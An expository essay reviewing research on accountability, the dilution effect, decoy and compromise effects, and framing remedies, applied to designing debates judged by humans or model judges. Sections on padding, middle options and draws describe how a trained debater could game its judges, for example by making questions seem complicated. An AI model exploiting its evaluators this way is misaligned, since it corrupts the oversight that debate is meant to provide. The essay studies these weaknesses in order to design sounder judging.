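The organisers also have to decide whether to ask for a score after each speech. These scores would show which arguments changed the judge's mind, but collecting them might change the verdict. They could also stop accountability from helping. Tetlock told Government Executive that accountability helps only if people do not feel pressure to justify what they have already said or done. A judge who scores side A at 80 after the first round, and expects to explain the final verdict, may spend the rest of the debate looking for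 reasons why 80 was right.

The organisers can avoid this by getting the interim scores from other people. In a three-round debate, one group of judges could stop and give a score after the first round, and another after the second. A third group would read the whole debate and give only a verdict. With 50 judges in each group, this would take 150 judges instead of 50. It is much cheaper with model judges, because the organisers can ask separate copies for the interim scores and take the verdict from a copy that has not given any.

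## How accountability increases the weight of irrelevant evidence

In Tetlock's study of a murder case, people who knew in advance that they would be accountable remembered more of the evidence, and all of it concerned the crime. The same thoroughness can make a judgment worse when some of the facts are irrelevant.

### The dilution effect

Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley (1981) asked people to predict a student's grades from how many hours he studied each week. People predicted very different grades for someone who studied 3 hours and someone who studied 31. When the description also mentioned irrelevant details, such as how many plants the student kept, the predictions moved towards the average, sometimes by a lot. This is the dilution effect, the weakening of a prediction when irrelevant information is added to relevant information.

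Under the rules of probability, an irrelevant fact doesn't change how likely a prediction is, because the fact is equally likely whether the prediction is true or false. Suppose a relevant fact makes someone 80 percent sure that a student has good grades. Learning that the student keeps plants should leave that figure at 80. But a person who treats the plants as evidence for a 50 percent chance, and averages the two figures, ends up at 65.

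Nisbett and colleagues explained the effect by similarity. A student who studies three hours a week closely resembles most people's idea of a poor student. The resemblance is weaker if the student also plays tennis and keeps plants, because people do not associate either with bad grades.

### Robert's grades and David's risk

Tetlock and Boettger expected accountability to strengthen this effect. They asked 160 students to read descriptions of two people, then estimate the grade average of Robert, a student, and how likely David, a psychotherapy patient, was to abuse a child. Half the participants believed their answers were confidential. The others learned before reading anything that researchers would interview them on tape about the kinds of information people use to form impressions.

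Some participants saw only relevant facts. They read that Robert studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and that David either had violent sexual fantasies and a drinking problem or did volunteer work at a school and wanted to adopt a second child. Others also read irrelevant facts, for example that Robert was cheerful and that David had hurt his back skiing. A third group read additional facts that supported the opposite prediction, and a fourth read additional facts that supported the same one.

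Participants who felt they had no useful information were told to predict an average grade of 3.0 for Robert, or to mark the midpoint, 6, on an 11-point scale for David. The table shows how far the average prediction was from those values in the direction the relevant facts supported.

| Facts provided | Grades, not accountable | Grades, accountable | Abuse risk, not accountable | Abuse risk, accountable |
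|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant only | 0.58 | 0.62 | 2.35 | 2.55 |
| Relevant and irrelevant | 0.32 | 0.11 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
| Relevant and contradictory | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Relevant and supporting | 0.67 | 0.78 | 2.65 | 3.65 |

In both scenarios, adding irrelevant facts moved unaccountable people's predictions a bit less than half of the way back to what they would have predicted with no information, and accountable people's predictions about four fifths of the way. Accountable people who knew only that Robert studied 31 hours a week would have predicted a grade average of about 3.6. With the irrelevant facts added, they would have predicted about 3.1, nearly the same as for a student they knew nothing about. Irrelevant facts moved their predictions almost as far as real evidence against a high grade average did.

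Each combination of conditions contained only ten people, and each figure in the table averages 20 predictions, ten for each direction of the evidence. The extra dilution under accountability was statistically significant in both scenarios, but only narrowly. The same 160 students made both predictions, so the agreement between the scenarios is weaker support than it appears.

This experiment met most of the conditions under which Lerner and Tetlock expect accountability to encourage careful thought. People learned about the interview in advance, did not know what the interviewer believed, and expected questions about how they had formed their impressions. Announcing accountability earlier or hiding the audience's views would therefore not have prevented the problem. The wording of the announcement may have contributed, because someone who expects an interview about the kinds of information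 they used has a reason to use many kinds.

### Why caution does not explain the result

Accountable people made more extreme predictions than the others when they had additional supporting facts, and they were no more moderate when they had only relevant facts. For David, the distance from the midpoint with the additional supporting facts was 3.65 among accountable people and 2.65 among the rest. Caution alone doesn't explain these results, because it should have made accountable people's predictions more moderate whatever facts they saw. Tetlock had to rule out the same explanation in the murder case.

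Accountable people may still have been cautious in a narrower way, willing to defend an extreme prediction when every fact supported it but not when they had a mixture of facts that an interviewer could ask about. They were also slightly less confident in their predictions overall.

Participants spent five minutes writing down their thoughts before each prediction, and their notes suggest that they were trying to find uses for the irrelevant facts. One reasoned that because Robert had never dated anyone for longer than two months, he must be emotionally unstable and therefore a weak student. Another took his cheerfulness as a sign that he was superficial. A third thought that playing tennis showed energy, which would help his grades.

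Tetlock and Boettger scored the notes for integrative complexity, the measure used in the experiment on four policy issues. When people saw irrelevant facts, those who were accountable scored 2.10 in both scenarios, while those who were not scored 1.50 for Robert and 1.60 for David. When people saw only relevant facts, accountability barely affected complexity in Robert's case. People with more complex thoughts made more moderate predictions if they had seen irrelevant facts (a correlation of −0.46 in both scenarios). They tended to make more extreme predictions if they had seen additional supporting facts, although this correlation could have been due to chance.

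This pattern fits the idea that accountability increases dilution by making people think in more complex ways, the same process that improved predictions in Tetlock and Kim's personality task. But complexity accounts for only part of the effect. When the researchers adjusted for complexity statistically, accountability still increased dilution significantly in Robert's case, and the remaining effect in David's case fell just short of significance. Complexity also did little to explain why unaccountable people diluted their predictions.

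### Assuming that the facts are there for a reason

The participants may have been right to use the extra facts. As the philosopher Paul Grice described, speakers in ordinary conversation mostly mention things that matter. A participant who read that Robert plays tennis could reasonably assume that the researchers included this because it was relevant to his grades. Tetlock and Boettger raise this objection themselves. They had told participants that the information might not be useful, and had used only facts that at least 80 percent of a separate group of students considered worthless for the prediction. But they had asked that group to judge whether the facts were relevant, whereas they gave the participants the facts as material for a prediction.

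Tetlock, Lerner and Boettger (1996) tested the objection by varying whether the convention applied. They told some people that the information had been screened for relevance, and others that it had not been screened and might include irrelevant facts. Accountable people diluted their predictions when they could assume the facts were relevant, but not when they were told the facts were unscreened. People who were not accountable still diluted theirs in that case. Accountability therefore seems to make people work harder from whatever they assume about the source. When they know that nobody has selected the facts for relevance, the extra effort can help them ignore the useless ones.

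Igou and Bless reached a stronger conclusion in *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* (2005), finding no dilution when participants had reason to doubt that the convention applied. Kemmelmeier reanalysed their data in *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?* (2007) and found only weak support for the conversational explanation. He found no support for it in a meta-analysis of earlier studies or in his own experiment with 224 people, where only those with a strong need for structure showed dilution. Igou defended the earlier work in *Additional thoughts on conversational and motivational sources of the dilution effect* (2007), and the cause is still in dispute. The 1996 result suggests that both sides may be partly right, and that the convention may matter most for people who expect to explain themselves.

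*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* raises a different challenge. It reports an experiment with simple visual material, where the researchers could calculate how strong the evidence was. People judged the mixture of relevant and irrelevant evidence accurately but overestimated the relevant evidence when they saw it alone, apparently because they filled in the missing features. Something similar could have happened with Robert. People who know only that he studies three hours a week may picture a thoroughly lazy student, and learning that he plays tennis and is cheerful may correct that picture.

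Tetlock and Boettger's scenarios had no known correct answers, so their results cannot show which predictions were more accurate. If hours of study predict grades less well than most people think, the diluted predictions may have been better. Even so, the predictions became more moderate because of information that people considered useless when asked about it directly, which is a poor reason to change a judgment.

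### Witnesses and auditors

In *The dilution effect*, Madsen, Hahn and Vorms (2017) moved the irrelevant facts into witness statements, so they no longer came directly from the experimenter. Participants read about a death in Paris and estimated how likely it was that a man called Siem had assaulted the victim. They then learned that Siem had threatened the victim several times in a dispute over drugs. Some also learned that Siem took long strides and liked bright clothes.

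| Source of the information | Change in belief, threats only | Change in belief, threats and irrelevant facts |
|---|---|---|
| No source named | +9.3 points | +4.8 points |
| Witnesses | +7.4 points | −1.4 points |

Among the 185 people kept in the analysis, irrelevant facts significantly reduced the effect of the threats. Madsen and colleagues take this as evidence that dilution does not depend on conversation. But a reader could assume that the court had some reason to hear about Siem's clothes, so presenting the facts through witnesses does not fully remove the expectation that they are relevant.

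A reliable witness described the threats and an unreliable one described the clothes. In a second experiment, 100 people estimated how a jury would react, and Madsen and colleagues swapped the witnesses for half of them. Dilution appeared only when the unreliable witness gave the irrelevant facts, and the researchers conclude that the reliability of that witness matters. The comparison cannot really show this, because the swap also had the unreliable witness describe the threats. That testimony lowered the estimate of guilt from 64 to 56 percent, so there was no increase in suspicion for the irrelevant facts to dilute.

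Auditors are useful to study because they routinely receive information from a company that may want to mislead them. *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode* (Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier, 2017) reviews research on how irrelevant evidence affects their judgments. Hackenbrack (1992) showed that such evidence made auditors' judgments of fraud risk less extreme. Hoffman and Patton (1997) and Glover (1997) also found this dilution, but accountability did not change it, possibly because auditors already expect a superior to review their work, so an experimenter's announcement of a review adds little.

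Favere-Marchesi and Pincus (2006), in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that accountability affected how often internal auditors showed dilution and how large it was. Whether the auditors reported to a higher or lower level made no significant difference. The evidence that professionals dilute their judgments is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that accountability increases dilution comes mainly from studies of students.

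### Removing the irrelevant facts

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three experiments, with 259 people in total, in which telling people to separate relevant facts from irrelevant ones did not reduce dilution. The effect disappeared only when people actively removed the irrelevant facts before making their judgment. Apparently, people can know that a fact is irrelevant and still be influenced by it while it remains part of the description.

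Eilifsen and colleagues had some auditors judge the risk of fraud as a probability and others as a frequency, meaning the number of cases of fraud among a group of similar companies. Judging frequencies reduced dilution but didn't eliminate it. The improvement was greatest when the irrelevant information made the company look good, which is the kind of information a fraudster would be most likely to supply.

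Glover found that time pressure also reduced dilution, presumably because auditors had less time to find meaning in irrelevant facts. Time pressure would be a risky remedy for a judge, since Kruglanski and Freund found that it strengthens primacy.

### Padding in a debate

A debater with a weak case can add points that are true but irrelevant. In *When intents to educate can misinform*, Powell, Bian and Markman describe misleading people with true statements as paltering, and argue that it works by violating the norms listeners rely on, including relevance. A rule against false statements would not prevent it. A limit on the length of speeches would discourage padding only by debaters who still have better points to make.

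Padding alone need not change who wins, because dilution moves a judge towards the middle but not past it. It can change the winner when something else already favours the other side. Suppose A's arguments justify 80 percent confidence in A, 30 points above an even split, but the judge leans 10 points towards whoever speaks last, which is B. Without padding, the judge is at 70 percent and A wins. Suppose B then adds irrelevant points, which weaken A's arguments by the same proportion as irrelevant information weakened the evidence in the predictions of Robert's grades. For an unaccountable judge, A's 30 points shrink to about 16, which leaves 56 percent after the lean towards B, and A still wins. For an accountable judge, they shrink to about 5, which leaves 45 percent, and B wins.

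The numbers are only an illustration. Padding could also hurt the side that uses it, because a judge knows which debater made each point and may conclude that a side offering trivia has nothing better. Tetlock and Boettger's participants, by contrast, read one description of one person. In the Paris case, however, irrelevant testimony from one witness weakened the effect of relevant testimony from another, so one speaker's irrelevant points can dilute another's relevant ones. Peters and Rothbart (2000), in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, found that irrelevant details can also strengthen a prediction when they are typical of the group in question, so a skilled debater might use them to support its own case as well as to weaken its opponent's.

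The organisers of a debate could tell judges that nobody has checked the speeches for relevance and that debaters gain only by winning. The 1996 experiment suggests that this would help accountable judges in particular. Kemmelmeier's results support also having judges delete the irrelevant points from the transcript before they decide. That works best when people agree on what is irrelevant. In a debate about how severely to punish someone, one judge may consider the offender's remorse central and another may consider it irrelevant, so deleting it could settle the debate before the judge has weighed the arguments.

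No experiment has shown whether accountability increases dilution in human or model judges of a debate. The detective-story debates do not answer this because their longer speeches added a relevant reason. A direct test would give accountable and unaccountable judges the same debate in three versions: the original, one where the losing side adds true but irrelevant points, and one where it adds a sound counterargument. Good judges would respond to the counterargument and ignore the irrelevant points. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable students responded to both kinds of addition by nearly the same amount.

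## How accountability favours middle options and easily justified ones

People who expect to explain a judgment look for things to say about it, which is one reason irrelevant facts can influence them. They look for reasons in the same way when they choose among several options. In *Reason-based choice*, Shafir, Simonson and Tversky (1993) proposed that people who feel torn construct reasons that settle the conflict and justify the choice to themselves and others. Some of these reasons have little to do with how good an option is, such as that it lies between two others or that the list includes a worse version of it.

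### Adding a third beer or television

In the compromise effect, people choose an option more often when it becomes the middle one of a set. In the attraction effect, they choose an option more often when a clearly inferior version of it, called a decoy, is added to the set. Simonson (1989), in *Choice Based on Reasons*, demonstrated both effects with 372 marketing students, who chose between products described by two numbers.

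| Original products | Third product | Share of the cheaper original | Share of the dearer original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beers: $1.90 with quality 65, $2.80 with quality 75 | None | 31% | 69% |
| Same beers | $2.20, quality 65 | 43% | 55% |
| Same beers | $3.10, quality 75 | 19% | 77% |
| Televisions: $299 with picture quality 80, $350 with 85 | $146, picture quality 65 | 48% | 43% |
| Same televisions | $503, picture quality 100 | 23% | 51% |

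The $2.20 beer cost more than the $1.90 beer and was no better, so almost nobody chose it, but adding it raised the $1.90 beer's share by 12 points. Adding the $3.10 beer likewise raised the $2.80 beer's share by 8 points. These results contradict most theories of choice, in which a new option cannot increase the share of an existing one.

The extra televisions were more extreme than the others, not inferior versions of them. The $299 set did 25 points better as the middle option than as the cheapest, and the $350 set did 8 points better as the middle option than as the most expensive.

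Some people chose the extra televisions, which complicates the comparison. In a choice between calculator batteries, Simonson avoided this problem by listing a third battery that students could not choose. One available battery lasted 12 hours and had a 2 percent chance of corrosion, and the other lasted 14 hours and had a 4 percent chance. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours and had no chance of corrosion, 66 percent chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours and had a 6 percent chance, only 40 percent did.

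### Choices the class would see

Simonson promised some of the students that their choices would stay confidential and told them not to write their names. The others learned that a booklet would list everyone's choices by surname, that the class would evaluate those choices, and that they might have to justify their own. These students printed their names on the questionnaire and initialled each page of choices.

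The next table shows each product's share when the decoy was a worse version of its rival, then when the decoy was a worse version of the product itself.

| Product | Confidential choices | Choices students might have to justify |
|---|---|---|
| $1.90 beer | 26% → 42% | 11% → 44% |
| $2.80 beer | 57% → 67% | 53% → 87% |
| Car with the smoother ride | 29% → 59% | 17% → 65% |
| Car with the better mileage | 31% → 69% | 34% → 83% |

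The average change was about 24 points among students whose choices were confidential and 41 points among those who might have to justify them. This difference was statistically significant, as it had been in a pilot study with 147 students. In Simonson's statistical model, being better than a similar decoy multiplied a product's odds of being chosen by about 3.2 in the first group and about 5 in the second.

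Students who might have to justify their choices also picked the decoy less often, in under 2 percent of cases compared with about 5 percent for students whose choices were confidential. They therefore made fewer obvious mistakes, even though the decoy influenced them more. They also seem to have considered what the class would admire. When the decoy was a worse version of the better beer, 87 percent of these students chose the better beer, compared with 67 percent of those with confidential choices. When it was a worse version of the cheaper beer, the two groups chose the cheaper beer about equally often.

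The result for middle options is much weaker. Across 11 products, expecting to justify the choice increased the compromise effect by an average of only 2.6 points, which was not significant. The increase was significant in the pilot study and in a separate analysis of students at Simonson's own university. Simonson suggests that students at the other two universities took the announcement less seriously. That is plausible, but analysing one university separately after the overall result was not significant makes a false positive more likely.

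### Safe choices and defensible ones

Simonson asked another 100 students to predict how the class would react to each choice. The students expected less criticism of a product that was clearly better than a decoy, and thought it easier to justify. They also expected less criticism of a middle product, but did not think it significantly easier to justify. Their answers about the middle product give little support to the suggestion in *Context Effects without Context* (2005) that a compromise might be easiest to justify when a person does not know which attribute matters more.

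Their comments show why. They called the middle option safe and said that choosing it showed a person had considered both attributes. But they also described people who usually choose it as "wishy washy" and settling for mediocrity. When asked which habit they would be more likely to criticise, 65 named avoiding middle options and 35 named choosing them. This mixed reputation may be why expecting to justify a choice strengthened the attraction effect more reliably than the compromise effect.

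In a third study, 21 graduate students thought aloud while choosing. One, who had rated distance as far more important than variety in a supermarket, first chose the nearest shop. The student then switched to the third shop after noticing that it was both closer and better stocked than the second, although this gave no reason to prefer it to the nearest.

When students chose a middle option, 71 percent of their spoken explanations were longer than the median, compared with 32 percent for other choices. These students were also more likely to mention both advantages and disadvantages. Simonson concludes that people use the third option to break a tie after weighing the attributes, and that these effects do not come from laziness. The recordings fit this account but cannot establish it, because every student saw the same lists and none thought aloud about the two shops without the third. The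 recordings therefore do not show how often the third shop changed a choice.

### What people think they can defend

Itamar Simonson and Peter Nye reported in 1992 that accountability reduced some errors, including the sunk-cost effect, but not others. The sunk-cost effect is the tendency to continue with something because one has already spent money on it. Many of the participants were business students whose training had warned them against this, so they probably knew which answer an evaluator would respect. Expecting an evaluation helps people less when they do not know which answer is approved.

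Simonson and Nowlis (2000), in *The role of explanations and need for uniqueness in consumer decision making*, found that giving reasons can also lead people away from the conventional choice. When people with a strong need for uniqueness, or desire to differ from others, explained their decisions, they tended to find unconventional reasons and then make unconventional choices, including when deciding whether to take a compromise option. Expecting evaluation by others or learning what others preferred limited this effect.

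These experiments suggest that accountability moves people towards whatever they think is easiest to defend to their expected audience. This would also explain why students conform to a partner's known views, since people rarely have to defend an opinion to someone who shares it. The result can be good or bad. In *Do the Right Thing*, accountable advertising staff relied more on their own judgment when the research contained little information about the question, which is a sensible choice to defend.

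The rule can easily become circular, because almost any choice can look defensible after someone has made it. In his second study, Simonson partly avoided this by asking one group of students what the class would criticise and comparing their answers with another group's choices. A designer would need similar evidence about an audience before using the rule to predict what a judge will do.

### Accountability compared with regret

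Connolly, Reb and Kausel (2013) tested justification again in *Regret salience and accountability in the decoy effect*, with 242 business students. Each student chose among three jobs or three job candidates, one of which was a decoy. In the control group, 68 percent chose the option that the decoy was meant to help, as did 76 percent of a group who expected to explain their decisions. Without a decoy effect, about half should have chosen it.

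The 8-point difference between the groups could be due to chance, but it is close to the 11-point increase Simonson found. In his study, products helped by a decoy won an average of 59 percent of choices when these were confidential and 70 percent when students might have to justify them. This experiment was too small to confirm or rule out an increase of that size. The announcement was also not very convincing, because only 49 percent of the accountable group said they had expected to explain themselves.

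After choosing, students described how they had decided. Of the 53 who pointed out that the decoy was worse than another option, 52 had chosen the better one. Accountable students pointed this out more often than the control group (38 percent against 15), though they also wrote much longer answers and so had more chances to mention it.

Connolly and colleagues told a third group that they might regret their choice. Only 41 percent of this group chose the option helped by the decoy. A smaller experiment with 62 students found a similar reduction, from 87 to 62 percent. The researchers conclude that people accept a weaker argument when they must satisfy others rather than themselves.

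The warning also resembles the instruction to consider the opposite, because it asks people to imagine that their choice was wrong. It may simply have pushed students away from whichever option first looked best. That would predict a figure below half, and 41 percent is slightly lower, but the difference is not significant.

### The dispute over decoys

Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, questioned whether decoys affect choices when options aren't presented as tables of numbers. They ran 19 studies in which people tasted drinks, looked at pictures or chose between familiar things, and found no attraction effect in any. In one, adding a diluted grape drink reduced the share of the normal grape drink from 53 to 39 percent, perhaps because the diluted drink made grape less appealing, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance.

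The same researchers also varied how the chances were shown while keeping the options the same. They offered 507 people a choice between a 73 percent chance of winning $197 and a 28 percent chance of winning $516, and gave some of them a decoy with a 23 percent chance of winning $507. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy doubled the share of people choosing the $516 gamble from 14 to 28 percent. When they appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share was 24 percent without the decoy and 26 percent with it. A second experiment with 791 people found nearly the same pattern.

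*More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, covering 23 kinds of product. Only 11 attempts found a reliable effect. Chance would produce only a few successes in that many attempts, so the effect was rare but probably real. Describing the options in meaningful words or pictures made the effect much smaller.

Simonson replied in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications* that such failures are unsurprising when people have stronger reasons for choosing or are unlikely to notice that one option is inferior. This is a reasonable objection to many of the product studies, since a decoy will not make someone who dislikes grape choose it. It explains the gamble results less well. People rarely chose the decoy in either format, so they could apparently see that it was inferior on the wheel too.

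Later researchers largely accept that the attraction effect depends on how the options are presented. Brendl, Atasoy and Samson (2022), in *Preferential Attraction Effects With Visual Stimuli*, describe the effect as robust with numeric options, and He and Sternthal (2023), in *Beyond Numbers*, say that it occurs reliably with numbers but not when people perceive the attributes directly. Simonson's students chose between options described in numbers, so his finding that justification strengthens the attraction effect may apply only where that effect occurs. The dispute is about decoys and does not settle how robust the compromise effect is.

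### Where a debate has a middle

Decoys are probably less of a danger in debates, which consist mostly of words, than in tables of ratings. But a debater could learn to supply numbers if they help it win.

A judge who scores a debate from 0 to 100 and worries about criticism may stay close to 50, a middle option that a verdict for one of two sides doesn't offer. Accountability does not always have this effect, since Tetlock's students barely moved towards the midpoint when they expected a partner with unknown views. A cautious score is harmless if the organisers only check which side of 50 it falls on, but if they use the scores to train the debaters, scoring a strong case at 60 instead of 90 weakens the reward for making it.

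Allowing the verdict "both have a point" gives a debater with a weak case a more obvious way to avoid losing. Suppose a win is worth one point and a draw half a point. A debater that wins one debate in five and loses the rest would average 0.2 points. If it could instead persuade every judge that the question was too complicated to decide, it would average 0.5. Training would then reward it for making questions seem complicated.

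Mentioning a third proposal can also make one of the original two the middle option. In a debate about how long a city may confine healthy-looking people who have been exposed to a dangerous disease, one side might defend 5 days and the other 14. The first side can make 5 days the middle option by mentioning that some people oppose any confinement, and the second can do the same for 14 days by mentioning a proposal for 40. The judge learns nothing about the disease or the value of liberty from either addition.

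The judge still chooses between 5 and 14 days, just as Simonson's students chose between two batteries after seeing a third that they could not have. If judges reacted as strongly as those students did, they would choose 5 days in 66 percent of verdicts in the first case and 40 percent in the second. People may not decide a moral question the way they choose a battery, so these figures only illustrate how large the effect could be. The opponent can also easily counter it by mentioning the opposite extreme, so that both proposals lie between two others.

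### When the middle is a good choice

Choosing the middle option can be reasonable under moral uncertainty, when someone is unsure which moral view is right. Suppose a judge gives equal weight to a view that puts liberty first and a view that puts safety first. The table gives invented ratings, from 0 to 100, for three policies, with separate ratings for the 14-day policy under two assumptions about the disease.

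| Policy | Liberty view | Safety view | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No confinement | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| 14 days, if symptoms appear within 10 days | 60 | 90 | 75 |
| 14 days, if symptoms appear after 20 days | 60 | 10 | 35 |
| 40 days | 0 | 100 | 50 |

If symptoms appear within 10 days, confining people for 14 days gives most of the protection with a moderate burden, and is the best of the three policies. If symptoms appear after 20 days, the same policy confines people for two weeks and then releases them before anyone can tell whether they are ill. This makes it the worst of the three, even though it is still the middle option. The averages assume that ratings from different moral views are comparable, which is disputed.

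de Clippel and Eliaz (2009), in *Reason-Based Choice*, explain both the attraction and compromise effects as a bargain between two criteria in one person's mind. Their solution is known as fallback bargaining. Each criterion starts with its favourite option and then accepts its next choice, until both accept the same one. In the disease example, liberty starts with no confinement and safety starts with 40 days. Both accept 14 days as their second choice, so 14 days wins.

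Choosing the middle option is a fair way to settle a dispute when all we know is how each side ranks the options. But it selects 14 days whether symptoms appear after 10 days or 20, because the rankings are the same in both cases. Anyone who can add a proposal can also influence the result. A judge who has heard how well each policy would work should use that information, not just the rankings.

An extreme proposal can sometimes be informative. If doctors sincerely recommend 40 days, symptoms may take longer to appear than the judge had assumed. That would be a reason to take longer confinement more seriously, but it could count against choosing 14 days as easily as for it.

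## Rethinking a question in the opposite frame

Adding a third option can change which of the first two people choose. A frame can do so without adding anything. Most of Tversky and Kahneman's students wanted to save 200 of 600 people for certain, but few would accept 400 certain deaths. A measure like the order gap shows how well a remedy works:

*frame gap = share choosing an option under one wording − share choosing it under the other*

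In the disease problem, the gap between the two wordings was 50 percentage points. Researchers have tried to shrink such gaps by having people explain their choice, think harder, argue for both options, or consider the question in the other wording.

### Giving a reason for the choice

In 1991, Miller and Fagley gave people the disease problem and several similar choices, each in one of two frames, and asked half of them for a rationale. They reported that the frame affected choices only among people who gave no rationale. Other psychologists have often cited this as evidence that explaining a choice protects against framing, but LeBoeuf and Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, point out that the results were uneven. Two problems showed a framing effect when people gave no rationale, and one showed an effect only when they gave one. On several others the frame made no difference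 in either group, so there was no framing effect for a rationale to reduce.

Sieck and Yates (1997) compared the effects of writing an explanation and expecting to write one. Before choosing, one group wrote down why their choice was the smart thing to do. A second group knew they would have to write about their choice after making it, and a control group wrote nothing. *Debiasing the Framing Effect in Younger and Older Adults' Medical Decision Making* (Woodhead, 2006) reports that the disease problem produced a framing effect in the control group and among people who expected to write, but not among those who wrote first. On a second problem, about a scholarship, neither procedure removed the effect.

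Even on the disease problem, an 18-point gap remained among people who wrote first. They had also spent 50 minutes on the problem before choosing. LeBoeuf and Shafir suggest that the delay may have distracted them from the original wording, in which case the writing itself may have contributed little.

In two studies, Takemura asked people to justify their choices, and the results differed. In the 1994 study, those who gave a justification showed no framing effect. In the 1993 study, 54 percent of those who gave one chose the gamble when the options were described as gains, and 81 percent did when they were described as losses. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect, because most people preferred the gamble under both wordings. LeBoeuf and Shafir reasonably object that a 27-point shift is just as large whether or not it crosses 50 percent.

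### Thinking harder about seven problems

LeBoeuf and Shafir ran a larger test with 365 Princeton students and seven framing problems. Half of the students had to briefly explain each choice. All of them filled in a questionnaire on need for cognition, or how much a person tends to think and enjoys it. If thought protects people from framing, the frame should have had less effect on students who explained their choices and on those who liked thinking.

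All seven problems produced a clear framing effect, and neither kind of thought reduced it. In the disease problem, 28 percent chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68 percent when they read about deaths. The researchers checked 28 ways in which explaining, need for cognition and the frame might have combined to affect the answers, and only one was statistically significant. In a choice between surgery and radiation, the frame had a significant effect only on students who gave a reason, the opposite of what would be expected if explaining reduced framing effects.

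One of the largest effects came from asking students a question of value, whether a tax system should treat poor or rich families more generously for each child. When the question described a benefit for having more children, students tended to favour the poor. When it described a surcharge for having fewer, they strongly favoured a larger surcharge on the rich. But a larger surcharge on rich childless couples is also a larger benefit for rich parents. If a rich childless couple pays a surcharge of $3,000 and a poor one pays $1,000, a rich couple saves $3,000 by having a child and a poor couple saves only $1,000. Students who wanted to help the poor under both wordings therefore ended up supporting opposite tax systems.

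Giving a brief rationale takes little extra thought, so this experiment alone could have missed a benefit of thinking more. In a second study, LeBoeuf and Shafir gave 292 students both versions of two problems, with about 50 minutes of other tasks between the two versions of the disease problem. Of the students who scored high on need for cognition, 79 percent chose the same programme both times, compared with 65 percent of the others, so the questionnaire measured something relevant to these choices. Yet the wording students saw first influenced both groups equally.

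In the first answers alone, the gap between the two frames was 32 points. Across both answers it was only about 14 points, because 21 percent of students switched in the direction the frames predict and 7 percent switched in the opposite direction. Thoughtful students seem to have recognised the second version and repeated their first answer, which the first wording had already influenced. When another team presented the two versions a week apart, students with a high need for cognition were no more consistent than the rest.

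Expertise and financial incentives do not reliably help either. LeBoeuf and Shafir cite studies in which experts were as susceptible as novices, and people with a financial incentive were as susceptible as those without one. By contrast, *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students* reports that lessons in probability and sampling partly reduced several framing effects among students and young doctors in Argentina. The researchers gave the same people the questionnaire before and after the lessons, so some of the improvement may have come from familiarity with the questions.

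### What the first wording leaves out

In the disease problem, someone can think carefully and still give an answer that depends on the wording. A person who reads that the first programme will save 200 people might write, "I would rather be sure of saving 200 than risk saving nobody." A person who reads that 400 people will die might write, "I can't accept 400 certain deaths when there is a chance that nobody dies." Both reasons are sensible, and each person could add similar ones, but nothing in the task requires the first person to work out that 400 of the 600 people would die.

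If two people who saw opposite frames have to restate the problem by writing down how many live and how many die under each programme, they produce the same table.

| Programme | Live | Die |
|---|---|---|
| First | 200 | 400 |
| Second, one chance in three | 600 | 0 |
| Second, two chances in three | 0 | 600 |

If people responded only to this table, the frame gap would be zero, since the table is the same whichever wording they started from. They would still have to decide which programme to choose. The table also cannot erase their first reaction. LeBoeuf and Shafir note that people who know both descriptions often feel pulled back and forth between them without ever combining them.

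In *Risky choice frames shift the structure and emotional valence of internal arguments*, Wall, Crookes and colleagues (2020) gave 170 people a version of the disease problem with 720 lives at stake, described in terms of either lives saved or deaths, and had them list their thoughts before choosing. People who read about lives saved listed about 1.2 more arguments for the sure programme than for the gamble, while people who read about deaths listed only 0.4 more. The first group also tended to think of arguments for the sure programme earlier. The researchers propose that early arguments for one option make it harder to think of arguments for the other. On this account, framing works a little like presentation order, because it affects which option's arguments a person thinks of first.

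In a second experiment, all 534 participants had to list arguments for both programmes. Some began with the programme their frame favoured (the sure programme for lives saved, the gamble for deaths), and others began with the other programme. The researchers repeated both experiments with a more vivid story about children with Ebola, with a photograph of a recovering child in one frame and of a child's coffin in the other. The table gives the frame gaps in percentage points. The last two columns are approximate because they come from the statistical models that Wall and colleagues report.

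| Story | Thoughts in any order | Favoured programme first | Other programme first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 16 | 40 | 17 |
| Vivid | 30 | 38 | 15 |

Arguing for both sides was not enough, since people who did so and began with the favoured programme had a gap of about 40 points. Beginning with the other programme reduced the gap by more than half but did not remove it. However, under either wording, people were more likely to choose whichever programme they had argued for first, so starting with the less favoured one introduced a second bias that counteracted the frame's. The frame may have influenced people as strongly as before.

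### Surgery or radiation

Medical researchers have tested remedies on the choice between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. In a 1982 experiment, McNeil, Pauker, Sox and Tversky asked physicians, patients and graduate students to make this choice. Surgery gave better odds of living for years but could kill the patient straight away. Only 25 percent of those who read how many patients survived each treatment chose radiation, compared with 42 percent of those who read how many died.

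Almashat, Ayotte and colleagues (2008), in *Framing effect debiasing in medical decision making*, gave 102 students three such cases. Some students listed the advantages and disadvantages of each treatment before choosing. In two of the cases, the frame affected the control group but did not significantly affect the students who made lists.

Woodhead used the same technique with 63 younger adults and 61 older adults (average age 77). The table shows how much more often, in percentage points, people chose surgery when they read about survival than when they read about deaths.

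| How the case gave the outcomes | Younger, no list | Younger, list | Older, no list | Older, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running totals | 38 | 22 | 0 | 45 |
| Numbers for each period | 38 | 17 | 43 | 40 |
| Life expectancy | 6 | 18 | 23 | 17 |

Woodhead concludes that the lists worked for younger adults, because none of their remaining gaps was statistically significant. But each percentage comes from only about 15 people, too few to detect a gap of 22 points reliably. Averaged over the three cases, the gap fell from 27 to 19 points among younger adults and rose from 22 to 34 among older ones. Both changes could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is not good evidence that lists help younger adults or harm older ones.

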